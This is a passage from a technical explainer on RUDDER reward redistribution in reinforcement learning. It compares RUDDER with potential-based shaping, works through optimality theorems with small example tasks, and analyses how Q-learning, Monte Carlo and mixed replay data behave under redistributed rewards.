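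Forbes and colleagues tested several schedules for cancelling a bonus with later penalties. In their small grid task, an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for entering a state shrank with each visit. In one setting, with γ = 0.995, agents without a bonus never learned the task. Agents with the plain bonus learned it but took 60.5 steps on average, partly because taking longer earned more bonuses. Cancelling each bonus one step later reduced the average to 36.3 steps, while cancelling them all at the end of the episode reduced it to 51.8.

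Both of these repayment schedules first subtracted the average bonus from each payment. Without this subtraction, neither version learned the task, and episodes averaged about 635 steps. All four versions have the same optimal policies as the original task, so their results differ greatly because of the learning process.

### When both rewards are Markov

A history potential is needed only because RUDDER allows rewards that depend on the past. Skalse and colleagues study rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state, in discounted tasks that never end. They prove that if two such rewards give the same return along every possible trajectory from the start, the rewards differ by potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero in every initial state. The rewards may differ freely on transitions that the agent can never reach. If the returns differ by the same nonzero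 constant on every trajectory, the potential has the same nonzero value in every initial state.

The reason is that any difference between the two rewards early in a trajectory must be cancelled later for the totals to match. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the second reward has given 3 more than the first by the time the agent reaches state *s*. Every continuation from *s* must then give 3 less under the second reward than under the first. Since the rewards are Markov, the total reward along a continuation can't depend on how the agent reached *s*. The shortfall is therefore a function of *s* alone, and this function is the potential. *Calculus on MDPs* contains a similar proof, modelled on the physics result that a force comes from a potential if the work it does depends only on where a path starts and ends.

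The argument carries over to undiscounted episodes if the state determines when the episode ends. An episode with a fixed number of steps therefore needs a step counter in its state. In these Markov tasks, strict return-equivalence is the same as shaping with a potential that is zero at the start and end of each episode.

### Is RUDDER a form of shaping?

The *Blog post to RUDDER* states that "RUDDER is not potential-based reward shaping". It argues that shaping adds to the original reward, while RUDDER replaces it, and that shaping leaves the delayed reward in place, so TD learning can still be exponentially slow. The RUDDER paper adds that shaping uses a fixed redistribution, whereas RUDDER's changes during training.

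Replacing R with R′ is the same as adding R′ − R, so the distinction between adding and replacing carries little weight. For RUDDER's optimal redistribution, the potential even has a simple form. Suppose the whole return G arrives in a closing step after the last action, and let q(s, a) be the Q-values of this delayed task under the current policy. The optimal redistribution pays the difference between successive Q-values, and compensation in the closing step restores the exact total:

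- First step: q(s₁, a₁)
- Each later step *t*: q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- Closing step: G − q(s_T, a_T)

The original rewards were 0 at every step and G at the end of the episode. The new rewards add to these the differences between successive values of a potential that starts at 0, takes the values q(s₁, a₁), …, q(s_T, a_T), and returns to 0. This is undiscounted look-back advice with Φ = q.

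In the two-step task with all reward at the end, suppose the second state records the first action and the policy chooses x and y equally often. K then has a Q-value of 5.5, and y after K has a Q-value of 6. For the episode K, y, the rewards are, in order, 5.5, 0.5 and 6 − 6 = 0.

The example also resolves the objection about delay. The formula still contains the delayed reward, but the potential cancels the part the agent could have predicted. If G is random, the shaped reward at the final step still averages zero.

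Ordinary state potentials can do much the same. Ng and colleagues point out that setting Φ to the optimal value function would make every optimal value in the shaped task zero. Their identity holds for any policy, so setting Φ to that policy's own value function makes the expected reward-to-go zero after every action, which is RUDDER's criterion for an optimal redistribution. The two versions differ in when they reward a lucky transition. If an action happens to lead to an unusually good state, the state potential rewards the agent on arrival. RUDDER includes the same amount in the reward for the next action, which therefore depends on two successive state-action pairs.

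A changing potential does not put RUDDER in a separate class from potential-based shaping either. As Forbes and colleagues note, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that shaping preserves the optimal policies even if the potential changes over time.

The denial is right about shaping in its usual, narrower form, where the potential is a fixed function of the current state. RUDDER's return predictor reads the whole sequence so far, so its output is a history potential. The method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer uses this potential directly, setting each reward to the difference between successive predictions. They also describe two other ways to divide the predicted return, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use later parts of the sequence to decide how much an earlier step contributed. Rewards computed in this way need not come from a history potential,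 even if their totals are exact.

In practice, the first difference is where the potential comes from. A designer shaping a grid task might use the distance to the goal as a rough estimate of the value function. RUDDER learns its potential by training a network to predict the returns of completed episodes, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance what counts as progress.

The two methods also differ in how the learner uses the rewards. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. Given the same experience, both make the same updates throughout learning, because under the Q-learning rule the shaped learner's estimate Q plus the potential Φ changes exactly as an unshaped learner's estimate would. For these learners, shaping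 with a fixed state potential helps as much as using that potential as an initial guess. Where the guess is poor, corrections must still propagate back from the delayed reward one step at a time.

RUDDER can avoid that process. If its redistribution is close to optimal, the average immediate reward for an action shows how good the action is compared with the others in the same state, so the learner doesn't need bootstrapping or the noisy sum of later rewards. In the developers' experiments on an artificial task, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than reward shaping, look-ahead advice and look-back advice as the delay grew. Those experiments compare particular potentials and learning rules. They can't show that potential-based rewards are slower as a class, because look-back advice could use RUDDER's own target, q(s, a), as a potential.

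## Which return-equivalent redistribution makes learning easiest?

Return-equivalent redistributions have the same optimal policy, but they differ in how much an agent can learn from a single reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compare them by the reward the agent can still expect after it has acted.

### Expected future reward

In an example task with two steps, the agent first takes a key or leaves it. With the key, it then goes left for a return of 10 or right for a return of 0. Without the key, the return is 4 whatever the agent does next. The state records whether the agent has the key, and all the reward arrives in a closing step after the last action.

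The best plan is to take the key and go left. But suppose the current policy goes right 70 percent of the time when it has the key. Under this policy, taking the key has a Q-value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and leaving it has a Q-value of 4.

Let R′_t be the redistributed reward at step *t*. The expected future reward, κ (kappa), is the average of everything that follows that step:

κ_t = E_π[R′_{t+1} + R′_{t+2} + … | s_t, a_t]

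The sum runs to the end of the episode, including the closing step. The Q-value in the redistributed task, q′, is the expected immediate reward plus κ:

q′(s_t, a_t) = E_π[R′_t | s_t, a_t] + κ_t

With all reward at the end, taking the key gives no immediate reward, and κ is 3. Suppose a redistribution instead gives 3 for taking the key, then 7 for going left or −3 for going right. The totals are still 10 and 0, but κ after taking the key is 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0. RUDDER calls a redistribution optimal if κ is zero after every step. The *Blog post to RUDDER* compares κ to the balance in a ledger of expected reward. An optimal redistribution immediately gives any change in the balance as reward, so the balance is always zero.

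This can save the agent many episodes. In the delayed task, taking the key leads to a return of 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. The average returns for taking the key and leaving it differ by only 1, and the agent needs about 21 tries to bring the standard error down to that size. Under the optimal redistribution, taking the key gives a reward of exactly 3 every time.

Only a learner that ignores later rewards gets this benefit. A learner that adds up the whole reward-to-go gets 3 + 7 or 3 − 3, which is the same 10 or 0 as before. RUDDER also has to learn from the same noisy returns that the key is worth 3, so the redistribution moves the hard part to the network that predicts returns. The hope is that this network can recognise patterns shared by many episodes, while a table of Q-values has to average each state and action separately.

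### Each reward is a difference of Q-values

Theorem 2 of the RUDDER paper shows why the optimal redistribution pays the differences between successive Q-values. It starts from an MDP with all reward at the end and a fixed policy π, whose Q-values in that delayed task are q(s, a). Among redistributions whose expected reward depends only on the current and previous state-action pairs, κ is zero after every step exactly when

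E[R′_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t, a_t] = q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

At the first step there is no previous pair, so the expected reward is q(s₁, a₁).

We can prove that κ = 0 implies this formula by comparing expected returns given the history up to step *t*. The expected return, including any reward already received, is the same in both tasks. In the delayed task it is q(s_t, a_t), because the agent has received nothing yet. In the redistributed task it is the sum of the expected rewards up to step *t*, plus κ_t. Since κ_t is zero, that sum equals q(s_t, a_t). Subtracting the same equation for step *t* − 1 shows that the expected reward at step *t* is the difference of Q-values.

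To prove the converse, we sum the differences from step *t* + 1 to the last step, *T*. The terms in between cancel, leaving q(s_T, a_T) − q(s_t, a_t). In the delayed task, a Q-value is the expected final reward, so the average of q(s_T, a_T) over all continuations from step *t* is q(s_t, a_t), and the expected sum is zero. The reward at the closing step is the difference between the actual return and q(s_T, a_T), which also averages zero.

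The same argument applies to any stretch of later steps, so each later reward averages zero on its own. Once the agent takes the key, its reward at step two averages zero, even though going left would earn 7.

If every episode returns either 1 for success or 0 for failure, the Q-value is the probability of success. The optimal redistribution then rewards each action with the change in that probability. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) uses the condition κ = 0 and the difference formula to assign reward to segments of a language model's reasoning.

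### Reading Q-values from immediate rewards

Under an optimal redistribution, the agent can recover the original Q-values, up to an offset, by averaging immediate rewards. This is Theorem 3:

q′(s_t, a_t) = E_π[R′_t | s_t, a_t] = q(s_t, a_t) − ψ(s_t)

Here ψ(s_t) is the average Q-value of the state-action pair before s_t. The formula follows from averaging the difference in Theorem 2 over all ways of reaching the current state and action.

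That average doesn't depend on the current action, because the policy chooses a_t from s_t alone. Once the state is known, the action gives no further information about how the agent got there. If the average did depend on the action, it would distort the comparison between actions. In the key task, the pair before the second step is "take the key", with a Q-value of 3. The offset is 3 for both left and right, so their immediate rewards are 7 and −3, and the gap of 10 is the same as in the delayed task.

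The two tasks therefore have the same advantage function, which is the Q-value of an action minus the average Q-value of the policy's actions in that state. Policy-gradient methods can use the redistributed reward in place of the Q-value, and the offset then acts as a baseline. The agent can also collect its data with a different policy. This changes how often it reaches a state by each route, and therefore the offset, but the offset still depends only on the state.

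When κ = 0, learning becomes a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent must find the action with the highest average immediate reward in each situation.

### Why the reward must remember the previous step

In the key task, there is only one way to get the key, so the optimal reward depends only on the current state and action. This isn't true in general. Suppose an agent can search carefully for a key, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, or quickly, which succeeds 40 percent of the time. An episode with the key is worth 10, and one without it is worth 0. At step two, the agent has only one possible action. The Q-values of the searches are 8 and 4, which gives these optimal rewards:

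| Search | Step one | Step two, with key | Step two, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 2 | −8 |
| Quick | 4 | 6 | −4 |

At step two, the same action in the same state earns 2 or 6, depending on the earlier search. The reward is second-order Markov.

For κ to be zero after both searches, the step-two reward must depend on which search came first as well as on whether the agent has the key. Suppose it depended only on the key, and was x with the key and y without it. Then 0.8x + 0.2y and 0.4x + 0.6y would both have to be zero, so x and y would both have to be zero. But the returns of episodes that begin with the same search must differ by 10 depending on whether the search succeeds, so x − y must be 10. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give a general version of this argument in their Theorem A3.

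The argument assumes that a step's reward can't depend on where the action leads. Shaping with the value function avoids the problem by dropping this assumption. The reward is then 10 immediately after a successful search, 0 after a failed one, and 0 at step two.

RUDDER's second-order reward violates the Bellman equation, which sets each Q-value equal to the expected immediate reward plus the expected Q-value at the next step. Suppose the agent chooses each search half the time. Two-thirds of its arrivals with the key follow a careful search, so the average reward at step two is about 3.3 with the key. Without the key, it is −5. For the careful search, the Bellman equation gives 8 + 0.8 × 3.3 − 0.2 × 5, or about 9.7, although the correct value is 8. For the quick search, it gives about 2.3 instead of 4. The errors arise because the averages at step two mix both searches, while the agent's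 actual future reward depends on which one it made. Averaging immediate rewards avoids this error because it doesn't use the next step's Q-values.

### Rewards with a longer memory

*Align-RUDDER* groups changes of state into about 20 kinds of event, then scores partial episodes against successful demonstrations with a method biologists use to compare proteins. The score can depend on every event so far, so the reward may depend on events further back than Theorem 2 allows.

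Patil and colleagues extend one direction of the theorem to this case. If the expected reward, given the current and previous state-action pairs, is the difference between their Q-values, then κ is zero even if the actual reward also depends on earlier pairs. The proof is unchanged because it uses only the sum of expected rewards.

The other direction also requires that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not affect the expected future reward. A three-step example shows why. The agent starts with A or B with equal probability and has no further choices. Both actions lead to the same states, and the return is always 0. The rewards are 0, −1 and 1 after A, and 0, 1 and −1 after B. After step one, the remaining rewards add up to zero in both cases. After step two, the last reward is equally likely to be 1 or −1. So κ is always zero, but the rewards at step two are not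 differences of Q-values, because every Q-value in the delayed task is 0.

### Optimal for one policy

"Optimal" here describes the redistribution, not the behaviour it leads to. Q-values depend on the policy, so a redistribution that makes κ zero for one policy usually won't do so for another. The table shows the rewards in the key task for two policies.

| Actions | Total | Optimal if the policy goes right 70% of the time | Optimal if it always goes left |
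|---|---|---|---|
| Key, left | 10 | 3, then 7 | 10, then 0 |
| Key, right | 0 | 3, then −3 | 10, then −10 |
| No key | 4 | 4, then 0 | 4, then 0 |

Suppose a learner uses the rewards for the 70 percent policy, looks only at immediate rewards, and never updates the redistribution. It learns to go left whenever it has the key, because 7 is more than −3. But it also learns to leave the key, because 4 is more than 3, so its return is only 4. A learner that maximises the full return on the same rewards takes the key and goes left, for a return of 3 + 7 = 10. The invariance theorem covers only the second learner, because the theorem is about total return.

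Once the agent has learned to go left, the old redistribution is out of date. Taking the key still earns a reward of 3, but κ after taking it has risen from 0 to 7. RUDDER therefore updates the redistribution during training. Under the new redistribution for the improved policy, taking the key earns a reward of 10, and the agent then takes it. This is a form of policy iteration, the standard method of alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it.

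It works only if the agent keeps trying the key. An agent that stops taking the key too early never learns to go left, so an updated redistribution still gives the key a reward of 3. In RUDDER's small artificial tasks, the agent usually chose a random action 20 percent of the time. With that much exploration, an agent that prefers left goes left 90 percent of the time, so the reward for the key is 9, which is enough.

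Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe how to repair an outdated redistribution by estimating κ and adding κ_t − κ_{t−1} to each reward. For the agent that now always goes left, this moves 7 from the second step to the first and turns the middle column of rewards into the right-hand one. The additions cancel over the episode, so the total does not change. The drawback is that the agent learns κ by TD, which again passes corrections back one step at a time, although TD only has to pass back the reward that the redistribution left in the wrong place.

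In *Align-RUDDER*, Patil and colleagues instead aim for the Q-value differences of an optimal policy, which they approximate from successful demonstrations. In the key task, the agent would then receive a reward of 10 for taking the key from the start. If the agent still goes right 70 percent of the time, κ after taking the key would be −7, so the redistribution would not be optimal for its current policy. It would still make the best first action look best immediately.

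### What the experiments measured

RUDDER predicts returns with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and can store information along the way. RUDDER's developers tested it on small artificial tasks and Atari video games.

One of the artificial tasks, Trace-Back, compares RUDDER with potential-based shaping. The agent starts in the middle of a 15 × 15 grid and makes 20 moves. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 at the second move but gains 150 at the end, for a return of 100. If it starts any other way, it gains 50 at the second move and nothing later. After the second move, the agent's choices have no effect and it moves at random. The agent has to learn that an immediate loss leads to a larger gain 18 moves later.

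The developers tested ordinary reward shaping, look-ahead advice and look-back advice, each with three potentials. The potentials came from RUDDER's LSTM: the expected redistributed reward, the expected sum of future redistributed rewards, and the predicted return. The table gives the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, before the agent reached 90 percent of the best return. For each kind of shaping, it shows only the result for the best potential. Q(λ) is Q-learning with eligibility traces. The grid grows with the delay.

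| Method | Delay of 10 | Delay of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 1,186 | 1,049 |
| Look-back advice | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| Reward shaping | 37,033 | 170,455 |
| Look-ahead advice | 43,089 | 181,974 |
| Q(λ) | 44,017 | 186,874 |

The main text gives p-values below 10⁻¹⁷ for all these comparisons, but the appendix lists values of about 10⁻⁷ for most of them at delays of 10 and 20. Chance is an implausible explanation in either case.

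In the RUDDER paper's results, the competitors' learning time seems to grow roughly with the square of the delay, although the paper calls the speed-up exponential. The time for Q(λ) grew by a factor of 4.5 when the delay doubled from 6 to 12, and by 4.2 when it doubled from 10 to 20. Exponential growth consistent with the first factor would have made the second about 12.

A likely cause of the gap between RUDDER and shaping is that the shaping methods kept the original reward of 150 at the end. A final potential of zero would have cancelled the predictable part of that reward, but the description of the experiment doesn't include one. The way RUDDER estimates Q-values doesn't explain the gap, because an agent using RUDDER's rewards with Q(λ) needed only 906 episodes at a delay of 10.

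The Trace-Back comparison also omits Monte Carlo estimation, which the appendix acknowledges solves the task very fast because almost nothing random affects the return after the second move. RUDDER's developers compared the two methods on The Choice, a noisier task where the first action earns a small bonus and later random events add or subtract much larger amounts. RUDDER needed about 3,500 episodes at a delay of 10 and 3,900 at a delay of 35, while Monte Carlo needed about 10,900 and 50,500. This is better evidence than Trace-Back that return prediction can filter out noise that plain averaging can't.

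RUDDER's developers report that it solved this task while the LSTM's predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a value function. The redistributed reward depends only on the change from one prediction to the next, so an error shared by both predictions cancels.

These experiments measure how quickly an agent reaches a good policy, so they don't test the invariance theorem. A reward that changed the total reward per episode could also do well on that measure. In Trace-Back, for example, a large bonus for going up and then right would break return-equivalence but probably help the agent solve the task sooner.

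The developers added RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, and compared the combination with PPO alone on 52 Atari games. They trained each agent for 200 million frames with three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO alone on 20. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29. The developers counted the other 23 for PPO, but two of them, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, were ties.

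These counts are weak evidence of a general advantage. If a fair coin decided each game, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would occur about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 21 about one time in three. The results are more striking on the four games that the developers selected for their delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 820 to 1,350 in Venture, and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. RUDDER sometimes did much worse on other games. In Hero, the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068. The developers attribute this drop to RUDDER redistributing rewards to events that didn't matter.

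The Atari agents did not train on an exactly return-equivalent reward either. Their updates mixed the original and redistributed rewards, and gave the redistributed reward less weight when the LSTM predicted the return badly. The LSTM processed the games in chunks of 512 steps, and the paper describes no compensation for the LSTM's errors in this set-up. The results therefore do not show how well an exact redistribution would work.

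*Align-RUDDER* addresses another weakness of the LSTM, its need for many training episodes. Patil and colleagues trained alignment and the LSTM on 2, 5 or 10 episodes of a task with a key and a chest, then checked whether the important actions received more than the average reward. They did 96 percent of the time with alignment and 46 percent with the LSTM. Patil and colleagues also used ten human demonstrations to train an agent to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft, with a reward only for the diamond itself. The agent succeeded in 0.1 percent of attempts, but it also imitated the demonstrations and used separately trained sub-agents for 31 subtasks, so this result doesn't show how much the redistribution helped.

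## What is lost when the redistributed reward depends on the past or the future?

The invariance theorem concerns the objective: moving the reward leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. But most learning algorithms never compare whole policies. They judge an action by the reward that follows it in a given state, or by one reward plus a stored estimate, and a redistribution can change both. In the appendix to the RUDDER paper, Arjona-Medina and colleagues call all reinforcement learning algorithms suitable for redistributed rewards, and report that TD, Monte Carlo and policy gradients all worked faster with them. That is too broad. In the two-step task, some standard algorithms settle on a worse policy however long they train, even though every total is exact. (The numbers for this task come from working through the update rules by hand, not from published experiments.)

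### Q-learning when the reward depends on the past

Suppose all the reward in the two-step task arrives at the end. Then the reward for x is 5 after K and 1 after N, and the reward for y is 6 after K and 2 after N. The second state doesn't record whether K or N came before it.

Let an agent choose at random at both steps and learn by Q-learning with shrinking step sizes. Its estimate for x settles at 3, the average of 5 and 1, and its estimate for y settles at 4. K and N both earn nothing at once and lead to the same state, so Q-learning gives each of them the value of the best action there:

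Q(K) = Q(N) = 0 + max(3, 4) = 4

The agent correctly prefers y to x, but it can only guess between K and N, so its average return is 4 instead of 6. A different mix of data doesn't help, because if the agent chooses K with probability p, the estimate for y is 2 + 4p and both first actions get that value.

Monte Carlo estimation on the same random data gives K a value of 5.5 and N a value of 1.5. The gap is the correct 4 because the average for K includes only episodes that began with K.

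Q-learning fails here because it solves a different problem. It replaces each reward with the average reward for that state and action in the data, and finds the best policy for the resulting MDP. In that MDP, K and N earn 0, x earns 3 and y earns 4, so "N, then y" is optimal. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) describes an earlier result of this kind. If the process is ergodic, which roughly means that long-run averages don't depend on where it started, tabular Q-learning converges to the values of such an auxiliary MDP. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) also contains a convergence theorem for non-Markov settings. The estimates in the two-step task converge too, so the failure comes from the values they converge to, which don't distinguish K from N.

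According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Q-learning works without a Markov process when the optimal Q-values depend only on the current state and action, even if the transitions depend on the whole history. The delayed two-step task violates this condition because y is worth 6 after K and 2 after N.

Redistribution can also make Q-learning choose the wrong action. Suppose the original rewards stay in place, but choosing N earns a bonus of 5 that is subtracted at the end of the episode. N now earns 5 immediately and K earns 4. Q-learning adds the same estimate for the second state to both. The later subtraction lowers that estimate, but this affects K as much as N. Q-learning therefore always prefers N, and its policy returns 2 instead of 6.

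This matters for the schemes of Forbes and colleagues, one of which cancels all exploration bonuses at the last step. They consider the delay useful because the agent can follow the bonuses for a while before it learns that they add up to zero. They also warn that if the bonuses are always positive, the agent may at first learn that places it visits early in an episode are good and places near the end are bad. This is why their second version subtracts the average bonus. According to their paper, the theorem ensures that the agent eventually unlearns such associations. That is true of a learner that compares whole returns, but one-step Q-learning may never unlearn them if the state doesn't record the bonuses already received.

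### Why some TD methods still work

Eligibility traces reduce the problem because they let part of the actual later reward reach the first action directly. When a TD learner with traces evaluates the random policy in the delayed two-step task, its value for K settles at 3.5 + 2λ and its value for N at 3.5 − 2λ. With λ = 0.9 these are 5.3 and 1.7, so the gap is 3.6 instead of 4. If the reward arrives *d* steps after the first action, and the action can't be identified from any state in between, the gap is 4λ^d, which is close to zero for long delays.

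Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that Q-learning on redistributed reward is justified if the immediate and future rewards are "drawn together", meaning both come from the same sampled transition. This condition works for κ, the expected reward after the current step. In the delayed task, the reward after K is 5 or 6, so TD sets κ to 5.5 after K and likewise to 1.5 after N. A Q-value at the second step includes the reward for that step, averaged over K and N, but κ leaves that reward out, so the averaging does no harm.

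κ is safe to use only while each reward depends on no more than the current and previous steps. If a waiting step separates the first choice from the second, the learner stores a single κ for that step, 3.5, which is an average over K and N. It passes this value back to both, so, like Q-learning, it can no longer distinguish K from N.

The choice of redistribution also matters. For the random policy, RUDDER's optimal redistribution assigns 5.5 to K and 1.5 to N, then −0.5 to x and 0.5 to y, regardless of whether K or N came first. Q-learning on these rewards learns the correct optimal values, 6 for K and 2 for N. The optimal redistribution is Markov in this task. This holds whenever the original reward is Markov and the transitions are deterministic, because the redistribution then reduces to shaping with the policy's value function. When transitions are random, as in the search for a key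 in the previous section, the second-order reward can distort Q-learning again.

### Why Monte Carlo keeps the order of the actions

For causal redistributions, the success of Monte Carlo estimation is not an accident of the example. Recall that H_{t−1} is the history potential, the amount by which the new rewards have exceeded the old ones before step *t*, and that the new reward-to-go is the old one minus H_{t−1}. Averaging over all episodes in which the agent takes action *a* in state *s* gives

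q′(s, a) = q(s, a) − E[H_{t−1} | s, a]

The order of the actions survives if the last term is the same for every action. Let *h* be everything that happened before the agent reached *s*. By Bayes' rule,

p(h | s, a) = p(h) p(s | h) π(a | s) / [p(s) π(a | s)] = p(h | s)

The policy's probability for *a* cancels, because the policy chooses *a* from *s* alone. Since the redistribution is causal, H_{t−1} depends only on *h*, so its average is a function of *s*. In the delayed two-step task, that average is −2 for random data, so the values of x and y both rise by 2, x from 1 to 3 and y from 2 to 4.

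Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the same cancellation in their Theorem 3, but the cancellation doesn't require an optimal redistribution. It works for any causal redistribution, however badly it places the reward, as long as the learner averages the whole reward-to-go and all the data come from one policy that depends only on the state.

### Mixed data can reverse the order

Many algorithms learn repeatedly from past episodes stored in a replay buffer, which then contains data from several policies. Even if each policy chose its actions from the state alone, an action in the mixed data can reveal which policy took it, and therefore what probably happened earlier.

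In the extreme case, the data contain x only after K and y only after N. With all reward at the end, x then appears to be worth 5 and y 2. The original rewards would give the right values, 1 and 2, on the same data.

The correlation needn't be perfect. Suppose the buffer holds 100 episodes from each of two policies. The first chooses K 90 percent of the time and x 90 percent of the time, and the second chooses each of them 10 percent of the time. On average, the buffer contains these episodes:

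| | K, x | K, y | N, x | N, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Second policy | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Delayed reward | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Within each policy's data, y averages exactly 1 more than x (5.6 against 4.6 for the first policy, and 2.4 against 1.4 for the second). In the combined data, x averages more than y, 4.28 against 2.72. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. In this task, it happens whenever the share of K among episodes with x exceeds the share among episodes with y by more than 25 percentage points.

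An agent that keeps collecting new data and discards the old will usually recover, because the newest episodes come from nearly the same policy, but an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes won't. Weighting the episodes can help, but the weights must correct for the actions before the state as well as those after it, and the usual correction for reward-to-go covers only the actions from the current step on. No weighting helps in the extreme case, because no recorded episode contains K and then y.

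RUDDER's theorem on learning from another policy's data doesn't cover such a mixture, since its proof assumes a single behaviour policy that depends only on the state. The issue largely didn't arise for the Atari agents, because their replay buffer trained only the network that predicts returns. The developers also left steps from a special exploration mode out of the policy updates, because a different policy had generated them.

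### Putting the past into the state

The direct remedy is to add the missing information to the state, which makes the reward Markov again. If all reward moves to the end, that information is ρ, the total reward earned so far. RUDDER's Proposition A8 shows that the optimal policies stay the same.

The proof first adds ρ to the state and leaves the rewards unchanged. This doesn't change the optimal policies, because ρ doesn't affect the original transitions or rewards. The proof then moves the rewards to the end, which is an ordinary redistribution. The final reward is Markov because it equals ρ plus the last original reward. Each Q-value rises by exactly ρ, because future reward in the original MDP doesn't depend on the reward already received.

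In the two-step task, the second state becomes two states, with ρ = 4 and ρ = 0, and Q-learning now gives K a value of 6 and N a value of 2. The mixed buffer is also no longer a problem, because the learner compares x and y only among episodes with the same ρ. In the extreme data set, y never follows K, so the learner lacks data for that case rather than learning a wrong answer.

Including ρ in the state makes the table larger. The proposition assumes that ρ takes finitely many values and that the state includes the time step. If the reward at each step is 0 or 1, there are *t* possible totals before step *t*, so an episode of 100 steps with one original state per step has 5,050 states instead of 100. If the reward is 0 or 1 at the first step, 0 or 2 at the second, and the nonzero reward keeps doubling, every sequence of rewards has a different total, and there are more than a million totals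 after 20 steps. For continuous rewards, Arjona-Medina and colleagues round ρ finely enough to distinguish optimal deterministic policies from the rest.

None of these extra states helps the agent act better. The gap between x and y is 1 for every value of ρ, but a tabular learner has to learn this separately for each value. A neural network may generalise across values of ρ, but it still has to fit a quantity that is irrelevant to the decision.

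If the redistributed reward is second-order Markov, adding the previous state and action to the state is enough to make it Markov. In a task with 100 states and 4 actions, this can create up to 400 copies of each state. *Align-RUDDER*'s reward can depend on every event so far, and Patil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it is Markov. They therefore recommend several standard methods for dividing a task into subtasks, including options and MAXQ, only where the redistributed reward is Markov.

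Including the past in the state helps a Q-learner, but it also creates a problem for RUDDER's return predictor. If the last state contains the running total of reward, a network can predict the return from that state alone and ignore the earlier actions that earned it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. They solve it by feeding the network differences between successive states. An agent that holds a key has its "key" bit switched on for the rest of the episode, but the difference is nonzero only when it picks the key up, so the network has to remember that event. In the Atari experiments, they likewise gave the predictor the accumulated reward as a target at the end without adding it to the states.

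### Letting the learner remember

A designer can use a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, which builds its own memory, instead of choosing what to add to the state. A recurrent critic (the part of an agent that estimates values) can assign different values to the second state after K and after N. The bootstrapped target for K is then correct.

But the critic has to learn what to remember, and it learns this from the same late reward that made the task difficult. The RUDDER paper reports that the project began four years earlier with a failed attempt to use an LSTM as a value function. It attributes the failure to the large variance of returns near the start of a sequence. RUDDER's LSTM instead began learning from errors at the end of the episode, where returns are easier to predict. The paper also lists very long sequences as a weakness of the LSTM.

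Giving memory to the policy but not the critic can make things worse. A policy that remembers its first action might choose x after K and y after N. Its fresh data then match the extreme replay buffer, and a critic whose only input is the current state assigns 5 to x and 2 to y. The cancellation in Bayes' rule fails because the probability of the action now depends on the past. The critic therefore needs at least the part of the past that the policy uses. The policy gradient remains correct if it uses the sampled reward-to-go and conditions on the same memory as the policy, since H_{t−1} is then a fixed offset for each history.

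Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, change the Q-function itself. They argue that the difficulty arises because delayed rewards are non-Markov, and they define a new Q-function for learning from other policies' data, with a proof of convergence. For tasks with large state spaces, they add a rule for decomposing this function, which makes training more efficient and stable.

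### When the reward depends on the future

No amount of memory helps if the reward depends on actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Suppose a redistribution pays twice the episode's return at step one and minus the return at step two:

| Actions | Step one | Step two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, x | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| K, y | 12 | −6 | 6 |
| N, x | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| N, y | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The totals are exact, so "K, then y" is still the best policy. But at step two, the reward-to-go is −5 or −1 for x and −6 or −2 for y, depending on the first action. It is 1 higher for x after both K and N, so recording the first action in the state makes no difference. More data makes the learner more likely to choose x.

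The benefit of choosing y arrives before the agent makes the choice. Switching from x to y raises the step-one reward by 2 and lowers the step-two reward by 1, so a learner that counts only reward from step two onward sees the loss but not the gain. If the redistribution gives *c* times the return at step one and the rest at step two, the step-two reward for y minus that for x is 1 − *c*. This difference is ½ when the return is split equally, zero when all of it is given at step one, and negative when *c* exceeds 1.

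The table compares three learners on random data. For each redistribution, it gives the values of K, N, x and y, in that order. The third learner credits every action with the return of the whole episode, including rewards from before the action.

| Learner | All at the end: K, N | All at the end: x, y | Twice, then minus: K, N | Twice, then minus: x, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 8, 0 | −3, −4 |
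| Monte Carlo with reward-to-go | 5.5, 1.5 | 3, 4 | 5.5, 1.5 | −3, −4 |
| Full return on every action | 5.5, 1.5 | 3, 4 | 5.5, 1.5 | 3, 4 |

Only the full return gives the right order everywhere. Any exact redistribution leaves it unchanged, so a learner that uses it makes the same updates as it would on the original rewards, and the redistribution can't help. The full return also includes noise from earlier steps, and it doesn't correct for mixed data. If x occurs only after K and y only after N, x gets a value of 5 and y a value of 2, even with the original rewards.

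REINFORCE can multiply each action's update by the full return or by the reward-to-go. Implementers prefer the reward-to-go because rewards from before an action normally only add noise. Once the past is fixed, their contribution to the update averages zero over the policy's possible actions, provided they don't depend on the action. In the example, the step-one payment does depend on the later action, averaging 8 in episodes with y and 6 in episodes with x. Leaving it out lowers the gradient in favour of y by 2, from the correct +1 to −1.

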